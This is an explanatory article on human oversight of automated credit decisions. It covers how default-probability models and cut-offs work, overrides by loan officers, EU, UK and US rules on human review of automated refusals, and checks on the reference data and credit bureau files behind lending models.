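# Human oversight of automated credit decisions: checking the data, explaining the result and overriding the model

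## How an automated credit decision is made and where people come in

In an automated credit decision, a computer system decides on a loan application without an employee reading the file. The system estimates how likely the applicant is to fail to repay, compares the estimate with a limit the lender has set, and approves or declines the application, often within seconds. Lenders like the method because it is fast and cheap and applies the same criteria to everyone. People still choose the model, take over some of the cases and monitor how the loans turn out. These jobs are all called human oversight, which causes some confusion because they are so different.

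Underwriting is the older word for deciding on a loan. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), a chapter in the US deposit insurer's manual for bank examiners, defines it as the process by which a lender decides whether an applicant is creditworthy and should receive a loan. This definition does not require a person to look at the case.

### From the form to the decision

Suppose someone applies online to borrow 10,000 for one year. The form asks for the usual facts, such as length of employment, time at the current address, whether the applicant rents or owns, and income. These examples come from the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), another chapter of the manual. Its pages are dated March 2007, but scorecards still work in much the same way. The lender's system then requests the applicant's file from a credit bureau, a company that collects lenders' reports on their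 borrowers. The file shows the types of credit the person uses, the balances, the payment history, and public records such as bankruptcies and court judgments. Lenders usually update it monthly, so it can be a few weeks out of date.

The system then runs checks that involve no prediction. It confirms the applicant's identity, looks for signs of fraud and applies policy rules, which are fixed conditions such as "no loans to anyone currently bankrupt". An application that fails a policy rule normally goes no further, however good the rest of it looks.

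If the application gets through, the model estimates the probability of default (PD), which is the chance that the borrower will default within a set period, often 12 months. Default means failure to repay as agreed, but that would include a payment two days late, so lenders set a threshold, usually at 90 days late, or sooner if they judge full repayment unlikely. Lenders choose this threshold, and the FDIC notes that banks differ in how they define a bad account.

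The traditional model is a scorecard. To build one, an analyst takes a sample of past accounts, sorts them into good and bad, and looks for the facts that best separate the two groups. According to the FDIC, the sample normally needs at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. The scorecard then assigns points to each of these facts about an applicant. In an invented scorecard with three items, the applicant might get 30 points for three years with the same employer, 55 for no missed payments in the past two years, and only 10 for a credit card balance at 85% of its limit, for a total of 95.

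A score of 95 only means that this applicant ranks above someone with 90. To turn the score into a PD, the lender looks up how many earlier borrowers with similar scores defaulted. If 140 out of 1,000 did, the PD is 14%. This step is called calibration, and a model is well calibrated when its predicted default rates match those the lender later observes. A model can rank people very well and still be badly calibrated, for instance because the economy has changed since the lender collected its sample.

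Machine-learned models do the same job with less help from the analyst. The usual kind starts from a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions (has the applicant missed a payment this year? is the card balance above 80% of the limit?) that sorts past borrowers into small groups with different default rates. A program chooses the questions by testing which ones best separate defaulters from other borrowers. A single tree is crude, so the program usually combines many. In these models, the effect of one piece of information can depend on another. A simple scorecard deducts the same points for a high card balance whoever holds the card, while a set of trees can treat that balance as a sign of high risk in someone new to credit and as harmless in someone with twenty years of on-time payments. But nobody can add up the result by hand, which makes a refusal harder to explain.

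*AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops that European supervisors held with 13 banks. The banks mainly used tree-based models for credit scoring, and none let a model keep learning once it was in use. This helps the people overseeing a model, because the version they are checking stays the same as the one that was approved until somebody changes it.

The last step is to apply the cut-off, the probability of default (PD) or score at which the automatic decision changes from approve to decline. Some lenders set a band instead of a single point and send everyone who falls inside it to a member of staff. Others use two scores, one from the application and one from the credit bureau, so some applicants pass one and fail the other. For these cases, the FDIC advises lenders to track how loans with each combination of scores have performed and adjust the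 cut-offs accordingly.

### What sets the cut-off

Say the lender earns 600 on the 10,000 loan if the borrower repays, after paying for its own funding and costs, and loses 5,000 if the borrower defaults, having recovered the rest. The loan runs for 12 months and so does the PD, so the two match. (With a three-year loan and a 12-month PD they would not, and the lender would underestimate the risk.) Write p for the PD. The expected profit is

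(1 − p) × 600 − p × 5,000 = 600 − 5,600p

and it reaches zero when p = 600 / (600 + 5,000), or 10.7%. That is the break-even PD. Below it the lender expects to make money on the loan, and above it to lose money. Every percentage point of PD costs 56.

| PD | Expected profit on the loan |
|---|---|
| 2% | 488 |
| 6% | 264 |
| 10.7% | about 0 |
| 14% | −184 |
| 20% | −520 |

So the applicant with 95 points and a 14% probability of default is refused, even though 86 out of 100 such people would repay. The lender loses more on a single default than it earns on eight good loans.

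The break-even figure applies to the next loan, not the average one. If half of a lender's borrowers have a PD of 2% and half have a PD of 10%, the average PD is 6% and the average expected profit is 264 a loan. If the next applicant has a PD of 12%, the expected profit on that loan is −72, even though a manager might conclude from the averages that there is room to relax the lending criteria.

A lender also doesn't have to set its cut-off at exactly 10.7%. The FDIC describes the choice as a balance between the revenue from approving more people and the cost of the extra bad accounts, often with marketing and service expenses included. A lender that distrusts its PDs might stop at 9%, and one that wants to grow might accept some loss-making loans for a while. The inputs to the calculation are estimates too. If a default turned out to cost 6,000 instead of 5,000, the break-even PD would drop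 to 9.1% even if no model had changed, and loans to people with PDs between 9.1% and 10.7% would have lost money on average.

### Overrides in both directions

An override is a person's decision that differs from the one the model and cut-off would give. The Open Risk Manual, an online reference work, divides overrides into those where a person accepts a risk the system rejected and those where a person rejects a risk the system accepted.

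A low-side override approves an applicant whom the model would decline. The earlier applicant with a PD of 14%, for example, was held back by a card balance at 85% of the limit. A loan officer finds a bank statement in the file showing that the applicant paid off the card last week, after the bureau's last monthly update, and approves the loan. A high-side override declines an applicant whom the model would approve. For example, an applicant has a PD of 6%, but the officer knows that the employer on the form is a factory that has just announced its closure, and declines the loan.

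(The names make sense on a scale of scores, where low is bad and a low-side override lets in someone from below the cut-off. On a scale of PDs it is the other way up, which trips people up regularly.)

Either decision makes financial sense only if the information the model lacked moves the applicant's real chance of default across the break-even point of 10.7%. The first officer must believe that the paid-off card lowers it from 14% to below 10.7%, a cut of about a quarter. The second must believe that the closure raises it from 6% to above 10.7%, nearly doubling it.

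A mistaken low-side override is also easier to detect than a mistaken high-side one. If a low-side override goes wrong, the lender loses 5,000 and the loan appears in the default figures under the officer's name. If a high-side override was wrong, the lender has passed up 600 and the applicant has gone without a loan, but no one finds out because there is no loan to show whether the applicant would have repaid.

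### Three places where people oversee the system

Overriding is the most visible form of oversight, but it is only one of the places where a person can step in.

People can act before the system makes any decisions, when they approve the model. Someone has to decide what counts as default, which past loans the model learns from, which facts it may use and where to set the cut-off. The FDIC expects a party independent of the model's designers to check it before the lender uses it.

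People can also review individual applications and either let the automatic decision stand or override it, and they can monitor results across all the loans. A simple test from the FDIC is to compare delinquency rates at each score interval and see whether they rise as the scores get worse. Monitoring is slow, though. If default means 90 days late and the first installment is due after a month, a loan made today can't count as a default for about four months, and the full record of a one-year loan takes more than a year to complete.

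Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, similarly divide oversight of AI systems in general into human-in-command (people hold ultimate authority over the system and its objectives), human-in-the-loop (people take part in the decisions) and human-on-the-loop (the system runs by itself while people watch and step in when something looks wrong). These categories fit lending only loosely. Their example of human-in-command is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects a system's individual predictions, which in a bank would be ordinary case review. For credit, it seems clearer to ask whether the person can change the model, one decision, or the response to a pattern in the results.

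These jobs can't replace one another. Case review, for example, can't reveal an error that shows up only across many loans. Suppose the model gives a large group of applicants a PD of 8% when the true rate is 13%. The lender approves them all, expecting to make 152 per loan on average, but loses 128 instead. An experienced officer reviewing one of these files would see nothing unusual, because it looks like the others and most people in the group will repay either way, 87 in 100 instead of 92. Over 1,000 loans, the error produces 50 extra defaults and leaves the lender 280,000 worse off than expected. Anyone comparing predicted with actual defaults would notice this, but a case reviewer could miss it for years. Even a reviewer with perfect judgment who sees 20 of the 1,000 files leaves the other 980 unchanged. The remedy is to recalibrate the model or move the cut-off.

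A reviewer who notices a pattern can report it. *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the European Central Bank's annex on the same 13 banks, lists feedback loops as an emerging practice, in which the experts who act on a model's outputs send back their observations to improve it. This helps only if someone with authority over the model receives the observations.

A good model can also be wrong about a single case. Part of this is chance. Of 100 borrowers with a PD of 4%, about four will default, and those defaults do not show that the model failed. But sometimes the model's data is wrong or incomplete, and then a person can improve on its result. The FDIC notes, for example, that some banks have not reported their customers' credit limits to the bureaus, and that the scoring model may then use the customer's highest past balance instead. Someone with a limit of 5,000 who owes 850, and has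 never owed more than 1,000, would appear to be using 85% of the available credit instead of 17%. A model that is perfectly calibrated across all applicants can still give this one a PD that is much too high. A portfolio report is unlikely to reveal the error, but a reviewer with a card statement could find it in a minute.

### How far lenders have automated

The best recent figures come from supervisors, and they show how many lenders use AI, not how many decisions are made without human review. Ten of the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops used AI for credit scoring, and the ECB says those ten make up about 67% of the large banks it supervises that reported having such a system in live use. That implies a total of about 15 banks, or roughly 14% of the 110 banks in the 2024 supervisory data that Singh and colleagues cite.

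This is far below the headline figures for AI use in banking. The European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that 92% of EU banks use AI, but that covers everything from chatbots to meeting minutes. Business Daily's *Credit risk assessment tops AI use by Kenyan lenders* reports a survey by Kenya's central bank in which half of lenders used no AI and 65% of the rest used it for credit scoring. That is about a third of all lenders surveyed.

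The 14% figure probably understates automation, because a conventional scorecard with a cut-off can approve and decline loans without anyone calling it AI. In November 2025, Singh and colleagues noted that it was still unclear whether logistic regression, a standard statistical method for building scorecards, would count as AI under the EU's AI Act.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is a survey of banks, insurers and other financial firms, run with the Financial Conduct Authority. Drawing on that survey, DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of responding firms use AI, and that no more than 9% expected to let AI agents do things like approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. An agent is software that works out and carries out its own steps. A scoring model with a fixed cut-off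 isn't an agent, so we can infer little from the 9% about how many loans are decided without human involvement. The monitoring figures are more worrying. Of the firms that answered the full survey, 94% had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring.

The banks in the ECB's workshops said that their credit models support human decisions, except for small retail loans, which they often automate. The 10,000 loan could well be one of those. Of nine answers about credit scoring that the ECB charted, four described AI as supporting the decision without making it, one described manual review of the AI's decisions, one reported no human in the loop, and three fell under "other". These are the banks' own accounts, and they do not all mean the same thing by a human in the loop. The ECB found that at some banks the person only explained the decision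 to customers who asked, which would be little use to an applicant with a legal right to have a person reconsider it.

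## Find out what human review the law requires

Even if a lender's staff explain refusals, the law may also require the lender to provide a person who can reverse them. This depends mainly on which country's law applies and how much of the decision the model made. The EU gives refused applicants a right to review by such a person, and it will soon also require lenders to put trained staff in charge of their scoring systems, even if no one complains. The UK gives applicants a similar right on different terms. US federal law gives them no general right to human review, although bank supervisors publish guidance on how lenders should manage their models.

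### The EU's ban on fully automated refusals

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the right clearly applies to the 10,000 loan. Only individuals have this right, so a sole trader can use it but a limited company can't.

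In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) described the "right" in Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the applicant never invokes it. A lender must therefore meet one of three exceptions before it switches the system on: the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, EU or national law authorises it, or the applicant has given explicit consent.

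A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must include the same protections. So any applicant lawfully refused by an automated decision can ask for human intervention. Under the GDPR's general rules on such requests, the lender has one month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex.

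The exceptions are harder for lenders to rely on than they look. A lender could nearly always pay someone to read the file, so it is hard to argue that automation is strictly necessary. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if the only alternative is no loan.

### When the score is already the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA case, after the German credit bureau. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the lending decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA. She appealed, and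 the court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU split Article 22 into three conditions and took them in turn.

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but the judges thought it broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, and the question from Wiesbaden already assumed that a computer produced the score.
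3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. Here the judges relied on a finding of fact by the German court, that a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

If the lender "draws strongly" on the score, then, the bureau has already made a decision under Article 22 by producing it.

The judges' main argument for this reading was that the alternative would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have rights against both companies but could get an explanation from neither. The bureau could keep its method secret because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't explain the method because it generally doesn't know it.

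As a result, the bureau also needs one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about whether German law supplied one, because the federal statute on scoring regulates the use of scores but not their production. The ruling also places human review at the bureau, whose employees can correct a score but can't grant a loan, so an applicant who wants the loan still has to go to the lender.

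In practice, a lender needs to know how often its staff depart from the score. Suppose 1,000 applicants fall below the cut-off on a bureau score and employees read every file. If they refuse 990 of the applicants, the lender will struggle to show that the score didn't decide the outcome. If they approve 200 after reading bank statements, it has a much better case. These figures are invented, and the judges set no percentage as a threshold.

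The case involved a score that one company passed to another. Many lenders, including the one in the running example, instead feed the bureau's raw data into their own scorecard, so the decision is the lender's automatic refusal, not the bureau's score. It is less clear what happens if the lender calculates the score in-house and an employee almost always follows it. The argument about the gap is weaker then, because the lender knows its own method. But a lender would be unwise to rely on that distinction, since review by an employee who never departs from the score may not count as human involvement.

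### Article 22 has not changed yet

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would rewrite Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moves the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The member states' governments, who negotiate through the Council, seem to have agreed with some of that criticism. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, presents a compromise that keeps the prohibition but would settle the argument about necessity in the lenders' favour. The preamble to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate from June, explains that a lender may automate a decision under the contract exception even if a human could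 have made it. If several automated methods would work equally well, the lender should use the least intrusive.

None of this is law yet. The governments announced their agreed position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February. The two sides can start negotiating only after that. Until they finish, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling apply. If adopted, the clarification would make automated refusals easier to justify, but applicants would keep their right to human intervention afterwards.

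### A wider right for consumers since November 2026

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive 2023/2225, contains a second right to human intervention that is easier to trigger than the one in the GDPR. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions made solely by automated means, while Article 18 of the Directive applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The European Parliament's official summary repeats the Directive's condition.

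If an officer reads every application with the model's 14% on the screen and then makes a real decision, Article 22 probably doesn't apply, because a person decided. The Directive still applies because the assessment used a model, so a lender can't avoid this right by adding a person at the first stage.

Human intervention has a fairly exact meaning in the Directive. The consumer can

- get a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing
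- put their own point of view to the lender
- ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision on the loan.

At the banks where the human in the loop only explained decisions to customers who asked, that person covered only the first of the three items. A lender that refuses someone credit must also tell them, where applicable, that it used automated processing, that they have a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the decision.

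The review doesn't entitle the applicant to the loan. Under the same article, a lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed, so a reviewer can't approve an application out of sympathy. The Directive doesn't define "likely" as a probability, but in the everyday sense an applicant with a 14% PD is likely to repay. The review has to be right before anyone signs, because a lender that later finds it assessed the borrower badly can't cancel the loan or worsen the terms on that ground, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information.

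Member states had until 20 November 2025 to write these rules into national law and had to apply them from 20 November 2026. Loans already running on that date mostly stay under the old rules. The Directive covers most consumer credit up to €100,000, but not loans secured by a mortgage, which have their own directive. Because a directive works through national law, a lender operating in several countries needs the wording of each country's law, including the procedure for requesting a review.

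### What the AI Act will add in December 2027

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on lenders that use AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), these include systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except systems that detect financial fraud. A model that scores only limited companies is outside this category.

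In the running example, the lender runs a fraud check before the PD model. The fraud check is exempt from the high-risk duties, but the PD model is subject to them if it counts as AI, which is unresolved for logistic regression. The exemption doesn't apply under the GDPR. An applicant whom the fraud check rejects automatically has still received an automated decision, so the lender needs an Article 22 exception for it.

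Article 14 of the AI Act requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, notice when it behaves oddly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. The article specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a computer recommends.

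Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system. A lender must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system's operation, keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses such a system in decisions about them. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that already apply to it under financial services law. A lender that builds its own model must comply with both articles, as developer and as user.

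Neither article requires a person to look at every application. This is fairly clear from Article 14, which requires checks of individual cases for biometric identification but not for credit. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. A credit officer who watches default rates and can suspend the model could satisfy much of Article 14 without reviewing any individual applications. Applicants' right to ask for human intervention comes from the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive, not from these articles.

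The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of these duties for credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Its preamble says that late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states made compliance harder than expected. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

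According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk duties only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. A lender could therefore keep an old scorecard outside Articles 14 and 26 by not updating it. This is a bad incentive, because a scorecard that nobody updates drifts out of calibration. Whether routine recalibration counts as a substantial modification is a question to settle with a lawyer before that date.

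The AI Act already imposes one weaker duty. Since July 2026, organisations have had to take measures to support their staff's understanding of the AI they work with. Previously, they had to ensure that staff understood it sufficiently. For people who oversee credit decisions, a stricter standard will apply again under Article 26 from December 2027.

### The UK allows automated refusals, with safeguards

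The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. The new articles remove the prohibition for most data, so a UK lender may refuse a loan automatically without meeting one of the three exceptions. The lender still needs an ordinary legal ground for using the data.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. This definition helps applicants because a lender can't escape the rules by having an employee simply sign off on the model's result. The UK sets this out in statute, while the EU reaches a similar result through guidance.

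Article 22B keeps tighter limits for sensitive data, such as information on health, religion or trade union membership. Lenders can come across such data in bank transactions, which may show union dues or payments to a clinic, and applicants sometimes disclose an illness to explain missed payments. If a significant decision relies even partly on such data, the lender can automate it only with explicit consent or on narrow legal grounds.

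Under Article 22C, the lender must tell applicants about automated decisions it has made about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Article 22D allows the government to specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement, so this part of the law could change without a new Act.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, wrote its guidance on AI and data protection under the old article. In it, the regulator says reviewers should actively check a recommendation instead of routinely applying it. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and they should weigh all the available information, including factors the system didn't consider.

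The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates consumer lending, published a review of AI in retail finance in 2026 after MPs criticised regulators, according to Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026). Because the review isn't a rule, an applicant who wants a person to review a decision should cite Article 22C instead.

### The US has no general right to a person

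In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to the reasons for the refusal, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets them see the credit bureau's report and dispute errors in it. Neither federal law requires the lender to have a person reconsider the application, though some lenders have a policy of doing so when a customer calls.

Colorado tried to go further with Senate Bill 24-205, its 2024 law on high-risk AI systems, which covers lending. As passed, the law let people correct wrong data and appeal an adverse decision, with human review of the appeal "if technically feasible". It treated a bank as compliant if the bank's regulator had published substantially equivalent rules on such systems.

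The legislature then postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026, and attempts to rewrite the law continued after that. This makes the 2024 text an unreliable guide to what a Colorado lender owes an applicant today. Lenders there should check the current statute before designing an appeals process.

### What separates a review from a signature

The EU's data protection authorities said in joint guidelines in 2018 that human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and capability to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds. The UK regulator's guidelines are much the same, and both can be turned into questions about what reviewers do on an ordinary working day.

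Suppose the applicant with the 14% PD asks for a review and sends the bank statement showing that the card is paid off. Can the reviewer open the statement, or see only the score? Can the reviewer approve the loan, or does the decision go to a manager who always says no? Does the reviewer have enough time? An employee with 200 reviews to finish in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, which is enough to find one figure on a bank statement but not to think about a complicated file.

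Re-running the model on corrected data is harder to classify as human review. Suppose the reviewer corrects the card balance and the system recalculates the probability of default (PD). If the PD falls below the cut-off of 10.7%, the applicant gets the loan and nobody objects to how the decision was made. But if the new PD is 11.5% and the reviewer sends a second refusal without further thought, the applicant who asked for a person has received another automated decision, based on better data. For a meaningful review, the reviewer would have to consider whether anything the model leaves out, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job, justifies a different answer, and be free to give one.

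A reviewer can do all this and still uphold most refusals. Most refused applicants have no new information that would cut their PD by a quarter, so a low override rate doesn't prove that the reviews are a sham. But a lender with a low override rate needs other evidence that its reviews are real, such as notes of what the reviewer read and why it didn't change the result.

### One refused applicant in Germany, the UK and the US

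| Rule | Who can ask for a person | When | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 (EU) | Any individual | After a significant decision made solely by automated means | Hear the applicant and change the decision |
| Directive 2023/2225, Article 18 (EU) | A consumer applying for credit the Directive covers | Whenever automated processing forms part of the assessment; from 20 November 2026 | Explain the assessment, hear the applicant, review the assessment and the decision |
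| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 (EU) | Nobody; the duty falls on developers and lenders | From 2 December 2027; older systems only if substantially modified later | Understand and monitor the system, override its output, stop it |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D | Any individual | After a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Consider the applicant's representations and change the decision |
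| US federal law | Nobody, in general | – | – |
| Colorado SB 24-205, as passed in 2024 | A consumer appealing an adverse decision | Start postponed to 30 June 2026; check the current statute | Review the appeal, if technically feasible |

The applicant with the paid-off card has the same problem in all three countries. The bureau's file is out of date rather than wrong, so a formal dispute with the bureau may achieve little more than the next monthly update would.

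In Germany, the applicant should write to the lender, enclose the bank statement and ask for human intervention under Article 22 and for the review that the Directive requires German law to provide. If the lender relied heavily on a bureau's score, the applicant can make a similar request to the bureau. The applicant can also complain to the data protection authority, but this is slow. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained in October 2018 and was still waiting for a final answer when the CJEU ruled in December 2023.

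In the UK, the applicant sends the same statement and relies on Article 22C. If the lender refuses to look at the statement, or takes more than eight weeks over the complaint, the applicant can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The service is free for consumers and can order a lender to put things right.

In the US, the applicant can ask the lender to reconsider, but the lender can decline. The applicant can then find out from the lender why it refused credit, confirm from the bureau's report that the card balance was the problem, wait for the bureau to receive the new figure and apply again. The second application may well succeed, again without anyone reading it.

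## Check the reference data

The applicant with the paid-off card lost a loan because one figure was out of date. A lender builds and tests its model on reference data, which consists of past loans, bureau records and recorded outcomes. A similar mistake in this data can distort the PD of everyone who applies. It is also harder to spot, because applicants never see the data and so can't complain about it.

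### Decide what counts as default, and by when

A lender has to decide how late a payment must be before a loan counts as bad, and also how long to watch each loan (the outcome window). For example, a lender might have 1,000 one-year loans with monthly instalments (the figures are invented).

| A loan is bad once a payment is | Bad within 12 months | Bad within 15 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days late | 110 | 120 |
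| 60 days late | 62 | 74 |
| 90 days late | 40 | 53 |

Someone who falls ill, pays the fifth instalment 65 days late and then catches up counts as bad under the 60-day rule but good under the 90-day rule. Someone who pays nothing from the tenth instalment onwards counts as good in a 12-month window, because that instalment becomes 90 days late only in month 13. The 12-month PD in the running example therefore misses people who stop paying near the end. These defaults cost the lender less than earlier ones, because by the tenth instalment a borrower owes only about a quarter of the loan. The same loans can have a PD of 4% or 5.3% depending on the definition and window, so anyone comparing two models should first check that both use the same ones.

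Analysts have a reason to prefer a loose definition of default, because it gives them more bad accounts to work with. At a default rate of 4%, a lender needs 25,000 loans to find the 1,000 bad accounts that the FDIC recommends for a scorecard. But a loose definition can also flag too many people, as Blattner and Nelson (2021) found in *How Costly is Noise?* when they used people's card, car and home-equity debts as a stand-in for mortgage default. Counting a single missed card payment caught the most mortgage defaulters, but it also flagged many people who kept paying their mortgage. Counting only payments at least 60 days late reduced the false alarms but missed more defaulters, and they settled on 90 days.

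EU banks have less freedom to define default when they calculate their capital. Article 178 of the Capital Requirements Regulation makes the usual 90-day definition compulsory, but the overdue amount must be material. For consumer loans, that means more than €100 and more than 1% of what the borrower owes. The European Banking Authority's (EBA) amended guidelines on this definition took effect on 19 October 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA publishes official translation of amended guidelines* (2026). They keep a separate 1% threshold for restructured debts. If a bank reschedules the loan of a borrower in difficulty and gives up more than 1% of the loan's present value, it should record a default. When a definition changes partway through the sample, the lender has to relabel the older loans, or its default rate will jump even if borrowers behave no differently.

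The reference data also needs a rule for unfinished loans. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which uses loans that the US online lender LendingClub made in 2012, counts only those that ended in full repayment or default. That is reasonable for loans so old, but it would make a batch of one-year loans look far too risky after six months, when the only finished loans are defaults and early repayments. Counting the unfinished loans as good would have the opposite effect, making the lender's newest customers look like its safest.

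### Trace every field to its source

Next, a reviewer can pick perhaps 50 loans, half of them defaults, and trace each field back to the application form, the bureau's reply or the payment system. The reviewer can then compare the file's totals with the ledger, the lender's accounting record of loans and repayments. Suppose the ledger shows 6,000 loans and 240 defaults, a rate of 4%, but the analyst's file has only 5,940 loans. The missing 60 are defaulted loans that the lender sold to a debt collector and then deleted from the system. The file therefore shows 180 defaults in 5,940 loans, or about 3%, with no sign that any loans are missing.

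The reviewer also needs to know when each field was filled in, because a model may use only what the lender knew when it made the decision. The number of calls from the collections department predicts default very well, but it is useless for a new applicant, who has had none. The interest rate can cause the same problem, though less obviously, because many lenders set it after judging the risk. *Hidden Tails* removes the pricing and repayment fields that LendingClub recorded only for accepted applicants. Bureau data is also a problem if the analyst requests today's files for loans made two years ago, since those files may already contain the default that the model is supposed to predict.

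A field can also record different things for different applicants. In LendingClub's records, the amount for a declined applicant is the amount requested, while the amount for a funded loan can reflect a reduction by the credit department. Someone who asked for 15,000 and got 10,000 is listed at 10,000, but would have been listed at 15,000 if declined. In a model that compares the two groups, this could look like a difference between the applicants.

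Written notes on how the data were prepared help with this check. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reports a rerun of a 2013 analysis, which Bücker co-wrote, of applications to a German bank. The published text omitted three of the rules for preparing the data, so Bücker had to recover them from the original scripts. The rerun also found two errors, one in a recoding of age and one in a duration field whose categories differed between the accepted and rejected files. Neither changed the conclusions, but they had gone unreported for more than a decade. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting*, which draws on discussions with US banks, identifies careful documentation of such choices as a common practice among banks with different models.

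### Compare past borrowers with today's applicants

Reference data can be accurate and still describe borrowers unlike today's applicants. Before computing any drift statistic, the reviewer can count the loans in the sample by product, customer type and the quarter in which they were made, and compare them with today's applications. If most of the sample is car loans from dealers, it provides little basis for scoring an unsecured loan requested online. If every loan dates from two years of falling unemployment, the PDs are probably too low for a recession.

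The German bank's sample was heavily skewed toward existing customers. The bank accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, taking 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones. New customers made up 40% of the applicants but, at these rates, only about 6% of the loans, or roughly 250. If they defaulted at the average rate, they accounted for about ten of the 169 defaults, which is far too few to show what makes a new customer risky.

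Sometimes the reference data contains no comparable cases. Bücker found that the lowest credit score among LendingClub's funded loans from 2014 was 662, and that 66% of declined applications had scores below that. A probability of default for someone with a score of 600 would be extrapolated entirely from people with higher scores.

### How accurate credit bureau files are

The best measurement of errors in bureau files is also old. In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), 1,001 randomly selected consumers reviewed their reports from the three national bureaus with a researcher's help and disputed anything that looked wrong and might matter. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) states that 26% of participants found a potentially material error, 21% got a bureau to change something, 13% saw their score change, and 5% moved to a better risk tier, which might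 have got them a cheaper car loan.

People quote the 21% most often, but the 5% is more relevant to a lender. More than half of the score changes were smaller than 20 points. Both figures are imperfect measures of the error rate, because a bureau has to delete any item it can't verify, even a true one, and can also wrongly uphold a false one. A year later, the researchers interviewed 121 people who had disputed items that the bureaus left unchanged. Of these, 31% accepted that the bureau was right, and the rest still thought at least one item was wrong.

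Newer US figures are less reliable. In Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* (2024), 44% of volunteers who checked their reports found an error, but only 27% found one in their debt information. The sample also included too many low-income households to be nationally representative. A representative survey by the same organisation in 2023 found that 11% of people who had ever checked a report had spotted an error. The volunteers had just read their reports with instructions on what to look for, while the survey relied on memory, so the true rate could be anywhere between the two.

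Complaints about credit reporting rose from 1.3 million in 2023 to 5 million in 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. NCLC (2026) lists problems such as debts from identity theft, records belonging to other people and living consumers marked as dead. Errors in credit files haven't necessarily risen as fast as complaints. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the regulator that receives the complaints, told ProPublica that bots and credit repair firms had flooded its system. But ProPublica counted more than 2.7 million complaints since January 2025 that ended without relief, so a lender can't assume that the credit bureau will have fixed an error by the time the applicant comes back.

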